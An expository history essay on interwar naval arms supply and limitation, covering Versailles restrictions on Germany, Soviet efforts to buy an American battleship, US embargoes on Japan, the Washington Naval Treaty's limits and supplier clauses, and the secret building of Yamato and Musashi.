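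Britain was receiving Japanese guns before the alliance ended. In August 1918 the British embassy in Tokyo arranged to ship 16 guns and their mountings from Yokosuka, and nine more if they were ready in time, according to a letter in JACAR's *For Britain Government Part 3 Tome (7)*. The letter does not give the guns' caliber, and they may well have been small.

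## Why could no great power cut off a rival's armor and guns?

In 1921 the five leading naval powers were the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. All five could build capital ships at home, so each had little power to deny another armor, guns or hulls. The harder cases came later, when the target country had lost a war (Germany), had let its heavy naval industry decay (the Soviet Union), or depended on imported metal and fuel (Japan in 1940 and 1941).

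### The five powers in 1921

Like the earlier list of makers, this table relies on general naval histories.

| Power | Armor | 14- to 16-inch guns | Gun mountings | Capital-ship hulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, 14- and 16-inch at sea | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes, 15-inch at sea and 16-inch in design | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes, at one state works | Yes, 14- and 16-inch at sea | Yes, based on Vickers designs | Yes |
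| France | Yes | Not at sea, where 13.4-inch was the largest | Yes, for 13.4-inch guns | Yes, but none completed since 1916 |
| Italy | Yes, at one works | Yes, 15-inch, for battleships it never finished | Yes, largely at works that British firms had founded | Yes, but none completed since 1916 |

Only France had a clear gap, in the largest naval guns, and it mattered little. French gunmakers had built even larger howitzers for railway mountings during the war, and could probably have made a bigger naval gun if the navy had ordered one. The navy was short of money and had abandoned five half-built battleships. Italy was more exposed, because it imported nearly all its coal, much of it from Britain. A British coal embargo would have hurt Italian shipbuilding far more than a refusal to sell guns. But it would also have stopped Italian trains and factories, so Britain could hardly have used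 it over a naval quarrel alone.

### Could the United States have stopped Japan?

The United States could not have halted Japan's battleship program in 1921 by refusing to sell to it, because Japan could make the ships itself. Denial leverage depends on four conditions, and this one, the first, was not met. That year the state yards at Kure and Yokosuka and the private yards of Mitsubishi and Kawasaki were each building a capital ship designed for 16-inch guns. Japan still imported steel, machine tools and nickel, so an American embargo would have had to target those.

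The second condition is that the suppliers act together. To cut off Japan, Washington would have needed Britain and France to join a policy that hurt their own exporters. Britain was still Japan's ally, and the British firms Vickers and Armstrong owned shares in Japan Steel Works. Most of the world's nickel came from Canada and the French colony of New Caledonia.

Japan would also have found new suppliers fairly quickly. Steel had been scarce during the First World War, but by 1921 mills in Europe and America were looking for orders. Switching might have delayed Japan by some months and raised the price it paid.

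Finally, Japan already had a large stock of ships and guns. By the end of 1921 it had ten modern capital ships with 96 guns of 14 or 16 inches, as well as spare barrels. A complete embargo might have kept this fleet from growing for a while, but would not have disarmed it.

Japan had even less to withhold from the United States, which made every part of a battleship itself and bought mainly silk from Japan. The United States could, however, outbuild Japan, and it used that threat in the bargaining at Washington.

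### Why governments paid for home supply

A home industry often cost more than buying abroad. Italy and Japan could sometimes buy American armor for less than the US Navy paid. Congress still wanted American armor for American ships from 1886 on, and Japan built its own armor works at Kure even though Vickers would gladly have sold it plate.

Countries could bear the extra cost of making armor at home because armor was a modest part of a battleship's price. Ordering from abroad risked losing the whole ship, as happened to the Ottomans and Chileans in 1914 when Britain took over battleships they had ordered from British yards.

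Governments had other reasons to buy at home. A foreign maker knew how thick a ship's armor was and how well it had done in tests. Worn guns needed new barrels in wartime. Steel and shipyard workers voted, at least in some of these countries, and their employers lobbied. These motives are hard to separate, since a minister who wanted to protect jobs would naturally talk about security. But even a government with no interest in jobs could reasonably have paid the premium as insurance.

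### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The Versailles Treaty, which took effect in January 1920, is the strongest example of denial by force. It left Germany six old battleships, six light cruisers and some smaller craft, and banned submarines. Germany could replace a battleship only after 20 years, with a ship of no more than 10,000 tons. German crews had already scuttled most of the country's modern fleet at Scapa Flow in June 1919.

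The treaty also restricted Germany's arms industry. Germany could make arms only in factories that the Allies approved, and had to close the others within three months. It also had to give up special machinery for making war material, and could not import or export arms. The Allies allowed Krupp to keep making a small number of heavy guns, while a competitor, Rheinmetall, made lighter ones. By Krupp's later account, the firm had to destroy more than 9,000 machines. It turned to locomotives, trucks and other civilian goods.

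Allied commissions of control enforced these terms. Their officers could go anywhere in Germany and demand documents, and Germany had to pay their expenses. They counted and destroyed weapons, and checked that factories had scrapped or converted their tools. Allied troops in the Rhineland put some pressure on Germany to comply. But German officials and companies hid equipment and delayed visits, and cooperation largely stopped when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, including Essen, in 1923. The naval inspectors left Germany in 1924 and the military ones in early 1927.

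Much of the evasion took place abroad. Krupp acquired a stake in the Swedish gunmaker Bofors, gave it patents and designs, and sent engineers to work there. In 1922 German shipbuilders, including Krupp's Germania yard, set up an office in The Hague that designed submarines for foreign navies. One boat, built in Finland, was the prototype for Germany's first new submarines in 1935. These arrangements preserved knowledge, which was easier to hide than a battleship or a forging press.

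In 1929 Germany laid down Deutschland, an armored ship with six 11-inch guns. Its builders claimed it was within the 10,000-ton limit set by the Treaty of Versailles, but it violated the treaty because it was at least several hundred tons too heavy. *Stalin's Big-Fleet Program* (Hauner, 2004) counts the ship as an early breach of the arms limitation treaties and notes that it fitted none of the categories in the Washington and London treaties, though Germany had signed neither of those.

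The Allies did not stay united. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a fleet of up to 35 percent of British tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45 percent, though Germany could match the British total in special circumstances, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *navies war and peace* (1974). France had not agreed to this, and Hauner calls it a clear breach of Versailles by Britain.

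Even then Germany needed time. It armed its next two battleships, Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, with 11-inch guns, partly because 15-inch guns and mountings would have taken longer. Bismarck, its first new ship with 15-inch guns, entered service in August 1940, so Germany went more than twenty years without completing a battleship comparable to its rivals'. Lack of money and Germany's own choices explain part of the gap, but the treaty was probably the main cause until 1935. All four conditions held for most of that time, though only because the Allies had first defeated Germany and then kept inspectors and troops there.

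### The Soviet Union shops for a battleship

Joseph Stalin decided around the end of 1935 to build an oceangoing fleet, according to Hauner. An April 1936 plan called for 15 battleships by 1947, and a revision two months later raised that to 24. Soviet yards could build large hulls, but the country had trouble with heavy guns, boilers and fire-control optics. Its three surviving battleships dated from before the revolution.

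Stalin's diplomats looked abroad for suppliers. Britain was uninterested and France reluctant. The Italian firm Ansaldo agreed to provide drawings for a 42,000-ton battleship, and another Italian yard built a very fast destroyer, Tashkent. The Soviets also turned to Škoda in Czechoslovakia for naval guns and to Brown-Boveri in Switzerland for turbines. They hoped to get the rest, and perhaps a complete battleship, from the United States.

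The Soviets started with armor. On November 24, 1936, their embassy asked for help getting the Navy Department to let steel companies sell heavy armor and its specifications, according to the State Department's *List of Papers*, which summarizes the correspondence. A separate buyer, the Carp Export and Import Corporation, wanted the material for battleships that Soviet workers would assemble at home. Sam Carp, whose sister was married to Soviet premier Vyacheslav Molotov, had founded the company that June to buy goods for Russia, as he later testified in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Investigation of Un-American Propaganda Activities in the U.S*.

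The Soviets seem to have wanted to learn how to make guns and armor as well as buy them, much as Japan had at Vickers. The Evening Star's *Battleship Construction* (1937) summarized a New York Times report that a Soviet commission was studying how Americans made both and had invited technicians to help set up plants in Russia. The commission was also negotiating for one 35,000-ton ship with nine 16-inch guns and hoped to buy three more. Two months later, the Evening Post's *Russian Navy* (1937) reported that Soviet agents had authority to spend $50 million on turrets, armor, engines and guns.

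The American government did not forbid any of this. In January 1937 the State Department told the embassy that it had no objection in principle, and told Carp that no treaty or law stood in the way except the Espionage Act. In March it objected to two parts of a proposed contract with Bethlehem, the 16-inch guns and the use of Navy facilities to test guns and armor. It expected to raise no further objection if those parts were removed, but armor and heavy guns were of little use without testing.

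Joseph Green, who ran the department's arms control office, recorded many of the later conversations in memoranda filed under "Armament Control/Military Secrets". In August 1937 Admiral William Leahy, then acting secretary of the navy, told him that the government's position was clear and that the difficulty was Bethlehem's reluctance to sign. Leahy explained that he doubted Bethlehem could make good enough armor without the Navy's constant help, and that he thought only naval arsenals could make 16-inch guns. Giving such help for a foreign battleship would go against government policy (memorandum no. 758). New York Shipbuilding also expected to need the Navy's help, which the Navy would not promise (memorandum no. 849).

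The Navy could therefore stop the sale without prohibiting it. The companies also depended on the Navy for future orders and would have been foolish to annoy it over one foreign contract.

Carp made matters worse. A manager named Sutphen, whose views Green recorded in memorandum no. 977, said that no shipbuilder trusted Carp or his associates enough to sign a contract. He thought the Soviets' official trading company, Amtorg, could have closed the deal without much difficulty. DuPont refused to sell Carp sample munitions because it believed he only wanted to copy them. In March 1938 Green proposed a meeting of all the companies and departments involved, but Carp put it off until he had been to Moscow, according to the State Department's memorandum no. 1023.

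President Franklin Roosevelt favored the sale more than the Navy did, but he was not consistently decisive. A State Department official who called the Navy in March 1938 found "considerable crossing of wires" there, according to Yost's memorandum no. 1058. He gathered that the Navy accepted the sale in principle but did not want to approve details until Congress had passed the Navy's own building program. In April the State Department recommended limiting the Soviet ship to 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns, matching the limits the naval powers were then discussing in London, and Roosevelt agreed to the tonnage. In June the department told the naval architect William Gibbs that American yards could not build his design because it broke treaty limits, but that he could sell the plans.

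That same month Stalin walked in on the American ambassador's farewell visit to the Kremlin and stayed for two hours. Hauner writes that Stalin wanted the Americans to build him a whole battleship and was prepared to pay Russia's prerevolutionary debts to speed things up. That November Gibbs sent a representative to Moscow to explain his plans, while his firm was still preparing revised plans within the treaty limits. The Soviets did not accept the plans, and in December the representative concluded that they mainly wanted a model for 16-inch guns.

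By 1939 the Soviets were also asking for two destroyers. In May the Navy objected to releasing the plans, but its attitude improved after Carp's lawyer went to Roosevelt. According to Green's memorandum no. 1938, Roosevelt had a long talk with the acting secretary, and in July the Navy approved most of what the Soviets needed, based on a memorandum the president had signed. The Soviet mission then received authority to buy the destroyers.

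The war in Europe ended the project. On October 3 the State Department passed on a warning from the Navy that American shipyards would probably be full (letter no. 2158). Gibbs gave up six days later. In November the State Department told General Electric's export company and five other manufacturers that, according to the Navy, naval expansion and the Maritime Commission's merchant ship program would strain the plants that made ships' machinery to the limit. According to an editor's note to the correspondence, the Navy wanted to give the companies an excuse to break off talks. By November 28 Gibbs wanted only "to give the project a decent burial" (Green's memorandum no. 2364). Hauner says the negotiations ended when the Soviet Union invaded Finland, but the invasion began on November 30, two days later.

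*United States-Soviet Naval Relations in the 1930's* (Maddux, 1976) treats the affair as an example of how a president's policy depends on his subordinates' cooperation. This fits 1939, when the Navy acted only after Roosevelt signed a memorandum. It fits the earlier years less well, because the official policy was only that the government would not object, and no company could build a battleship on that basis.

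Germany became the Soviet Union's main supplier after the two countries signed their pact in August 1939. More than 60 Soviet experts arrived in Berlin that October with a very long list of requests, including plans for Bismarck, naval guns of all calibers and the hulls of two heavy cruisers. Germany delivered one unfinished heavy cruiser, Lützow, in 1940. The Soviets also redesigned two battlecruisers for surplus German 15-inch guns, which never arrived. Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union and had little reason to hurry the deliveries.

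None of Stalin's battleships was finished. Hauner thinks the program was impossible even in peacetime, and says Soviet factories could not yet make or test 16-inch guns. He is probably too pessimistic about the guns, since a Soviet 16-inch gun went through firing trials in 1940. American help probably would not have produced a ship in time. The American battleship North Carolina took 41 months from keel laying to commissioning. At that pace, a ship begun for the Soviets in mid-1938 would have been ready in late 1941, months after the German invasion. The State Department had also told the Soviet ambassador in December 1937 that the United States could not deliver a warship if his country was at war when the ship was completed.

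### Scrap and oil

By 1940 Japan was building Yamato and Musashi, the largest battleships in the world, each displacing more than 60,000 tons and carrying nine 18-inch guns. The United States could not have stopped their construction by refusing to sell armor. But Japan bought most of its imported scrap iron and about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, which gave Washington some leverage.

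The American restrictions began with requests that companies not sell aircraft and certain materials to countries that bombed civilians. *Peace and War*, a State Department history, calls these requests "moral embargoes". They had no legal force, but legal controls followed.

| Date | American measure | What Japan was doing |
|---|---|---|
| July 1939 | Notice that the 1911 trade treaty would end in six months | Fighting in China |
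| July 1940 | Export licenses required for aviation fuel and the best scrap | Pressing Britain and France to close supply routes to China |
| September 1940 | Ban on iron and steel scrap, from October 16 | Moving troops into northern Indochina |
| December 1940 to February 1941 | Licenses required for iron ore, steel, copper, nickel and other metals | Allied with Germany and Italy since September |
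| July 26, 1941 | Freeze on Japanese assets | Occupying southern Indochina |
| August 1941 | No further oil shipments | Deciding whether to go to war |

The scrap ban caused trouble but not a crisis, because Japan had built up stocks and could use more pig iron, some of it from Manchuria. It still commissioned Yamato in December 1941, fourteen months after the ban began. The four conditions came close to holding for oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined the freeze, so Japan could not buy enough oil elsewhere, and its reserves would last about two years at most, less if it fought.

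Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to cut off oil completely. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued in the 1970s that he intended to let some through, but that officials, above all Dean Acheson of the State Department, refused to release the money to pay for it. They argued that by the time Roosevelt found out, reversing the decision would have looked weak. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks the full embargo was deliberate and was meant partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. The first account describes how the embargo worked in practice, but Roosevelt did let it stand.

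Historians also disagree about how far the freeze caused the war. Herbert Feis, in *The Road to Pearl Harbor* (1950), stressed that Japan's leaders had to choose between a settlement and war while their oil ran down. Paul Schroeder, in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941* (1958), put more of the blame on the American demand that Japan leave China, which ruled out a narrower agreement. On July 2, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had already resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

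The embargo probably had more effect on the timing of the war than on the underlying quarrel. Each month of negotiation now used up fuel that the navy would need in a war, so officers who wanted to fight could argue that waiting was the riskier choice. On September 6 an imperial conference agreed to complete preparations for war by late October if diplomacy had not succeeded.

### The price of denial

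The oil embargo suggests that the four conditions are not sufficient. They cover whether a target can make, buy or store a product, but not whether the target can seize it. The Dutch East Indies produced more oil than Japan used, and the United States, Britain and the Netherlands were too weak there to protect it. Japan captured the oil fields in early 1942. A supplier that wants to withhold something vital must therefore be able to defend the other places where its rival might get it, or offer terms that the rival would prefer to fighting.

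Germany could not seize what it lacked in the 1920s because it was disarmed and partly occupied. Denial kept it weak for longer than it did any other great power, but this required a world war and then years of inspections and garrisons, which the Allies grew tired of before Germany did. American obstruction of the Soviet purchases took much less effort, but it also achieved less and gave Stalin one more reason to make a deal with Hitler.

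## Did the concentration of industry help the naval powers agree on limits?

The five leading naval powers could not disarm one another by refusing to sell arms, but they agreed to limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan gave up dozens of capital ships, and all five powers accepted caps on the warships they could build and sell to others. These powers had nearly all the factories that could make a battleship, which probably made it harder for outsiders to undermine the treaty. This concentration explains much less about why the powers wanted limits or why some accepted smaller shares than others.

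### Hughes's offer

The conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, who presided, surprised the delegates by listing the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should give up. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) gives the figures below, which count unfinished ships at their planned tonnage. The bottom row is calculated from those figures.

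| Power | New ships | Tons | Older ships | Tons | Total tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 618,000 | 15 | 227,740 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 4 | 172,000 | 19 | 411,375 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 7 | 289,100 | 10 | 159,828 | 448,928 |
| Total | 26 | 1,079,100 | 44 | 798,943 | 1,878,043 |

Newspapers reported the offer as 66 ships of 1,878,043 tons, but the tonnage includes four British ships that the yards had not yet begun, and the count leaves them out. The offer covered 70 ships if those four are counted, or 66 ships of 1,706,043 tons if they are not. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) puts the four among the 66, which contradicts the offer's lists. Some of the 19 older British ships had also gone for scrap before Hughes spoke, so his total overstates what Britain still had to give up.

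Japan refused to give up Mutsu, a new battleship with 16-inch guns. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, the final treaty let the United States complete two of its unfinished battleships, Colorado and West Virginia, to preserve the ratio between the fleets. The treaty also let Britain build two new battleships.

### The limits

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) prints the full text, which names the ships each power could keep. The table gives the tonnage kept by France and Italy in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than the tons used for the other powers. The ships to scrap are those that had to be scrapped at once.

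| Power | Ships kept | Tons kept | Older ships to scrap | New ships given up | Later cap, tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 15 | 13 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 20 | 4 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 10 | 6, plus 8 only planned | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 0 | 0 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 0 | 0 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

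No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers agreed to lay down no new capital ships until November 12, 1931, apart from the two British ships and a few that France and Italy could begin from 1927. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. After the pause, a navy could replace a ship once it was 20 years old.

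The treaty also restricted refits. The three largest navies could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and torpedoes to each ship they kept, but they could not fit bigger guns or, with a minor exception for one British ship, change the side armor.

The British scrapping list included Dreadnought and two ships Britain had taken from the Ottomans in 1914, Agincourt (formerly Osman) and Erin (formerly Reşadiye). Countries had six months after the treaty took effect to make the condemned ships useless for war, and another twelve to finish destroying them.

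The treaty restricted smaller warships less. It capped each navy's total tonnage of aircraft carriers and limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked.

### Rules for suppliers

Four articles dealt with countries outside the treaty. Article XV barred yards in the five treaty countries from building warships over the treaty's size and gun limits for outside countries. Under Article XVI, a government whose yards took a warship order from an outside country had to tell the other four when the contract was signed and the keel laid, and give them the ship's dimensions. Article XVII barred a power at war from using warships that its yards were building for another country. Article XVIII barred the powers from giving or selling their own warships to any foreign navy.

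Had these rules applied earlier, Article XVII would have stopped Britain from using the Ottoman and Chilean battleships in 1914. Article XVIII would have blocked the American sale of two old battleships to Greece that year and Britain's sale of Almirante Latorre back to Chile in 1920. The treaty did not take effect until August 1923, so the conference passed a separate resolution to cover ship sales until then. The resolution appears in the contents list of the conference record published by the U.S. Naval War College (1921).

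Article XVII protected the treaty's ratios as well as foreign buyers. Britain had gained four large ships from foreign orders when the First World War began. Without the article, a power with a busy export trade could have taken over warships it was building for other countries, which did not count toward its own limit. The powers evidently took this seriously, since Article XVII was one of only two articles they could not suspend in wartime.

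Countries outside the treaty could still buy new battleships of up to 35,000 tons. Hughes had wanted to ban construction for foreign navies, but the final treaty did not include the ban. Britain had the largest export business, so it probably had the most to gain. In 1924, the American naval mission to Brazil recommended two 35,000-ton battleships, the largest the treaty allowed, at a time when the US Navy could not begin any of its own.

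Britain had to pass a law before it could keep these promises. Leo Amery, the government's spokesman, told the Commons when he introduced the bill in July 1922 that the government had no power to stop a private firm from building ships of any size or type (Hansard, 1922). Under the new law, anyone building a warship or delivering one abroad needed a license from the Admiralty, which could inspect the yard. Offenders risked a £100 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the ship. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, thought losing the ship would be the most effective penalty (Hansard, 1922). India adopted the same licensing rule, according to CaseMine's *The Indian Naval Armament Act, 1923* (1923).

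The law also restricted the Admiralty, which could refuse a license only if this was necessary to keep Britain's treaty obligations (Hansard, 1922). Parliament thus gave the government control over warship exports to uphold an agreed limit, and took care that it could not use that control to deny ships to other countries for other reasons. Until then, the British government had no legal power in peacetime to tell Vickers and Armstrong whom to build for, and it gained that power because of the treaty.

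### The case that concentration helped

Hughes gave a version of this argument in his opening speech. He said the five powers had been invited because, as a result of the war, they "control in the main the armament of the world". In 1914 eight leading naval powers were building dreadnoughts at home. By 1921 the Allies had disarmed Germany, Austria-Hungary no longer existed, and Russia's naval industry was in ruins. A treaty signed by the other five could therefore cover almost every yard able to build a modern battleship.

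Firms from five countries had bid to build Argentina's dreadnoughts in 1909. Four of those countries had now signed the naval treaty, and the Treaty of Versailles prohibited the fifth, Germany, from exporting arms. A buyer who wanted a 45,000-ton ship could no longer play one supplier off against another.

The American proposal on aircraft is more direct evidence that specialized industry made limits easier. Hughes did not propose a cap on naval aircraft because, according to his document, it would not be practicable when navies could readily adapt some commercial types. Navies could not turn liners into battleships, and armor and gun plants had little civilian use, so the powers could limit battleships without having to regulate an ordinary industry.

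The powers had less success restricting arms supplies to China. In May 1922 the British foreign secretary, Curzon (1922), wrote that the British delegation at Washington had made "a determined effort" to get the powers to reaffirm their 1919 embargo, which was working badly. The conference passed resolutions on many Chinese questions, including the size of China's armies, but the Naval War College's list of them contains none on the embargo. Many countries made rifles, and the war had left huge surpluses. The comparison with battleships is imperfect because the powers also had competing interests in China, whereas few of them had much at stake in whether Brazil got a bigger battleship.

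Slow construction also helped. A power that secretly laid down a battleship would gain nothing from it for about two years, and rivals that found out early could start ships of their own. Leaving the treaty legally gave no head start either, because a power had to give two years' notice, after which the treaty ended for everyone.

The weak point in this argument is that a yard can build a ship faster if its guns and mountings are ready, a possibility that had frightened the Admiralty in 1909. Hughes's proposal would have banned the manufacture of parts for hulls, engines and guns before a government had authorized the ship they were for, and required each power to give the others a list of such parts. The final treaty left out both rules and let the powers keep the guns of scrapped ships by taking them ashore. The US Army later used some of the 16-inch guns made for canceled ships to defend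 the coast.

### The case against

The treaty limited ships but not the number of armor plants, gun shops or slipways a country could own, and each of the five signatories kept the industry it had. If controlling production had been central to the agreement, the text would probably have covered it in more detail.

If the supply clauses were meant to exploit the industry's chokepoints, they also covered the wrong stage of production. They applied only to complete ships, although more firms had always made hulls than armor, guns or mountings. They did not prevent a British or American firm from selling armor plate, an 18-inch gun, plans or training to a foreign yard. Japan had used purchases of this kind to learn to build battleships.

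Walter Elliot, a junior member of Parliament, saw part of the problem during the debate on the British bill. He pointed out that Spain had not signed, and that German engineers could set up yards and arsenals there to build oversized ships for, say, a South American republic. Soviet Russia might do the same. Amery's law could not have applied to a yard at Ferrol, even one with British partners.

Elliot was right that knowledge could move abroad, as Krupp's engineers and Germany's submarine designers were already showing, but a battleship industry would have been much harder to move. Spain had only just finished the battleship Jaime I, after years of wartime shortages. A Spanish yard would have had to find a supplier of heavy armor and guns, or a buyer willing to wait while it built the plants to make them. Concentration did help in this respect, though more because the industry was so hard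 to establish elsewhere than because of anything the signatories had written.

Hardly anyone tested the rules on oversized ships in the 1920s. No South American navy ordered a new battleship between the wars. The clearest test came in 1938, when the limits of a later treaty kept American yards from building William Gibbs's design for Stalin. The simplest explanation for the lack of tests is that few countries outside the treaties had the money or the desire for such a ship, though the rules may also have deterred buyers.

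The types of ship that the treaty capped do not fit the industrial argument very well either. The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, which needed neither thick armor nor heavy guns. The argument does fit the cap on battleships, which few countries could make, and the failure to cap submarines and cruisers, which many could. But according to Lee, Britain tried to persuade the conference to abolish submarines and failed. France was the main opponent, and as long as other navies had submarines, Britain would not accept a cap on the cruisers and destroyers it needed to hunt them. The number of yards able to build each type had little to do with this dispute.

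### The threat to outbuild

The United States had a different kind of leverage in the ships it was already building. In 1916 it had adopted a program of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 one of these ships, Maryland, was complete. Hughes offered at the conference to scrap the other 15. He said his government had spent over $330 million on them and that some were between 60 and more than 80 percent finished.

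The treaty's tables give a separate count of capital ships built after the Battle of Jutland in 1916. These ships would matter most in a future war. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the treaty and Hughes's offer.

| Power | Complete, begun or ordered by November 1921 | Planned only | Allowed by the treaty before 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Britain | 5 | 0 | 3 |
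| Japan | 8 | 8 | 2 |

If all three countries had finished the ships in the first column, the United States would have had more than three times as many modern capital ships as Britain and twice as many as Japan. Hughes offered to give up most of that lead in return for equality with Britain and a lasting advantage over Japan. He did not threaten to build the ships if the others refused, but he hardly needed to, since 13 of them were on American slipways and two were afloat.

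Britain could have kept its naval lead only by answering the American program with a much larger one of its own. It had the yards and gun shops for this, but the money was harder to find. The newspaper owner Lord Rothermere was campaigning against "the folly of the big battleship", and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the age of the capital ship was over, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Lee told the House of Lords that Britain had made a "voluntary surrender of our historic supremacy on the seas", but he had signed the treaty and was defending it, so he had reason to make the concession sound generous.

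Japan was in a worse position. According to an online encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, its capital ship fleet was 55 percent the size of America's when the talks began, but its economy was only 18 percent the size. The navy already took about a third of the Japanese government's budget. Finishing the eight ships in the first column would have been a great strain, and Japan probably could not have afforded the eight planned ones.

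Japanese naval leaders disagreed about what followed from this. The head of the Naval Staff College, who advised the delegation, believed that the United States could build almost without limit and that Japan therefore had to prepare as thoroughly as possible for war. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, who led the delegation, saw that limits would also hold down the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Conference of 1921-22* points out. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 percent.

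Kato's reasoning makes sense only if the threat came from American construction. The United States could add to its own fleet until Japan could not afford to keep up, but it was not threatening to withhold anything Japan needed for its battleships. Building on that scale required a large domestic industry that no foreign supplier could interrupt. If the US Navy had still needed British gun mountings, Britain could have slowed the 1916 program by refusing to deliver them, and Hughes would have had less to offer.

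The threat had weaknesses, however. Congress had grown tired of paying for the program, and in 1921 it had asked the president to seek an agreement with Britain and Japan. Some of the ships Hughes gave up might never have been finished. British and Japanese diplomats could read about Congress's reluctance in American newspapers, but they could not be sure it would stop funding the program, particularly if the conference failed and the American public blamed Britain and Japan.

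Japan's agreement depended on concessions as well as on American shipbuilding. Japan kept Mutsu, and in Article XIX the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without such bases, the US fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan. Kato may have valued that promise as much as a few extra battleships.

### How much is left for industry to explain?

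Historians more often attribute the treaty to Britain's economic weakness (as Gamble notes in a dissertation on the British decision), to voters and newspapers hostile to arms spending, and to the American codebreakers who read Tokyo's instructions and learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent. Money and politics explain well why all three governments wanted to stop building. The codebreaking helps explain why Hughes held out for 60 percent, but Japan would have had little reason to accept that figure if it had expected to do better in an arms race.

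Industrial capacity therefore still explains a substantial part of the shares. Concentration, in the sense of having few suppliers, explains less, because it had not led to limits before. When governments discussed limits on armaments at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, the battleship industry was at least as concentrated as it would be in 1921. Japan was only beginning to build its own battleships in 1907, and Krupp made all of Germany's heavy guns. Yet both conferences produced little more than resolutions saying that limits were desirable. Hughes blamed Germany, one of the best-equipped makers, which had declared itself "absolutely opposed" to discussing disarmament at the second conference.

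By 1921 the war had removed that obstacle and left the other governments with heavy debts. It had also reduced the number of countries with a working battleship industry, so the effects of concentration are hard to separate from those of Germany's defeat.

A smaller naval industry outside the treaty would probably not have prevented the agreement. Hughes's offer covered only the three largest fleets, and he was content to leave France and Italy for later. If Spain had been able to build 45,000-ton battleships, one or two of them would have been only a nuisance to navies with 10, 18 and 22 capital ships. But Britain could hardly have agreed to stop building for ten years if Krupp had still been free to arm a new German fleet.

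## Could a battleship be built in secret?

The naval treaties did not provide for inspectors, so each government had to find out for itself what its rivals were building. It could usually count their battleships, but it could not estimate their size accurately. In 1937 and 1938 Japan began the giant battleships Yamato and Musashi. The American naval attaché in Tokyo had the correct number of ships by January 1938, but for years most foreign estimates of their size were at least a quarter too low.

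### What outsiders could see

Naval attachés, officers posted to foreign embassies, did much of the watching. Before the First World War the British attaché in Berlin toured Krupp's works, but a host could always refuse such visits. In the 1930s six of the attachés in Tokyo belonged to an informal "Attachés' Club", according to NavWeaps, and most of them reached similar conclusions about Japan's new ships.

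Attachés also read budgets. In December 1936 the American ambassador reported that Japan's published figures implied about 130 million yen for new warships in the coming year (Grew, 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). The total showed that a large program was starting, but not what kind of ships the navy would buy.

Newspapers carried more detail, some of it wrong. At the end of 1937 the Giornale d'Italia, a Rome paper close to Mussolini, wrote that Japan was building three 46,000-ton battleships with 16-inch guns, according to Papers Past's *Reply to Japan*. Another press report, Papers Past's *A Bigger Navy*, says Americans took the article seriously because it agreed with most of what they had already heard. The Italian attaché in Tokyo also believed the 46,000-ton figure, and in February 1938 the New York Herald Tribune reported that Japan had tested model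 hulls for ships of up to that size, according to Papers Past's *Strong Cruisers*. This agreement may have meant little, because the two newspapers and the attaché may all have been repeating the same rumor.

The best safeguard against secret building was that battleships were large and took a long time to build. A hull occupied one of a few known slipways or building docks for a year or more. Thousands of workers saw it there, and reporters and attachés could hardly miss the launch.

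Displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, was harder to judge because it depends on length, beam (width), draught (depth below the waterline) and hull shape. An observer who knew the length exactly but guessed 10 percent too low for both beam and draught would underestimate displacement by 19 percent. The draught at launch helped little, because a new hull floated high without its turrets and much of its armor. Observers could not see the armor's thickness from outside, and an 18-inch gun looked much like a 16-inch one from a distance.

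Germany's 1937 agreement with Britain limited its battleships to 35,000 tons and required it to report the main features of its ships. Germany declared Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but naval histories put it at about 41,000, some 17 percent over the limit. *Asia's Arms Race*, by the political scientist Robert Farley in 19FortyFive, says that Japan also built ships slightly larger than the treaties allowed, though it does not name any.

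### How Japan hid Yamato and Musashi

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Its navy had never liked being held to 60 percent of the American tonnage. Once the limits expired at the end of 1936, the navy could try to make up for smaller numbers with better ships. The American attaché, Captain Fred Rogers, obtained secret testimony in which the navy minister told the Diet that Japan might gain "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality".

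The new ships were 121 feet wide, and the Panama Canal's locks were only 110. An American battleship of the same size could not have used the canal and would have taken years to design and build. Keeping the ships secret would delay an American response and so prolong Japan's advantage.

Kure laid Yamato's keel on November 4, 1937, and Mitsubishi laid Musashi's at Nagasaki on March 29, 1938, according to Navypedia's *Yamato battleships*. The navy banned photography and built a roof over part of the building berth. It also put up a huge rope curtain and, at Nagasaki, a 400-ton camouflage net, according to Weapons and Warfare (2020).

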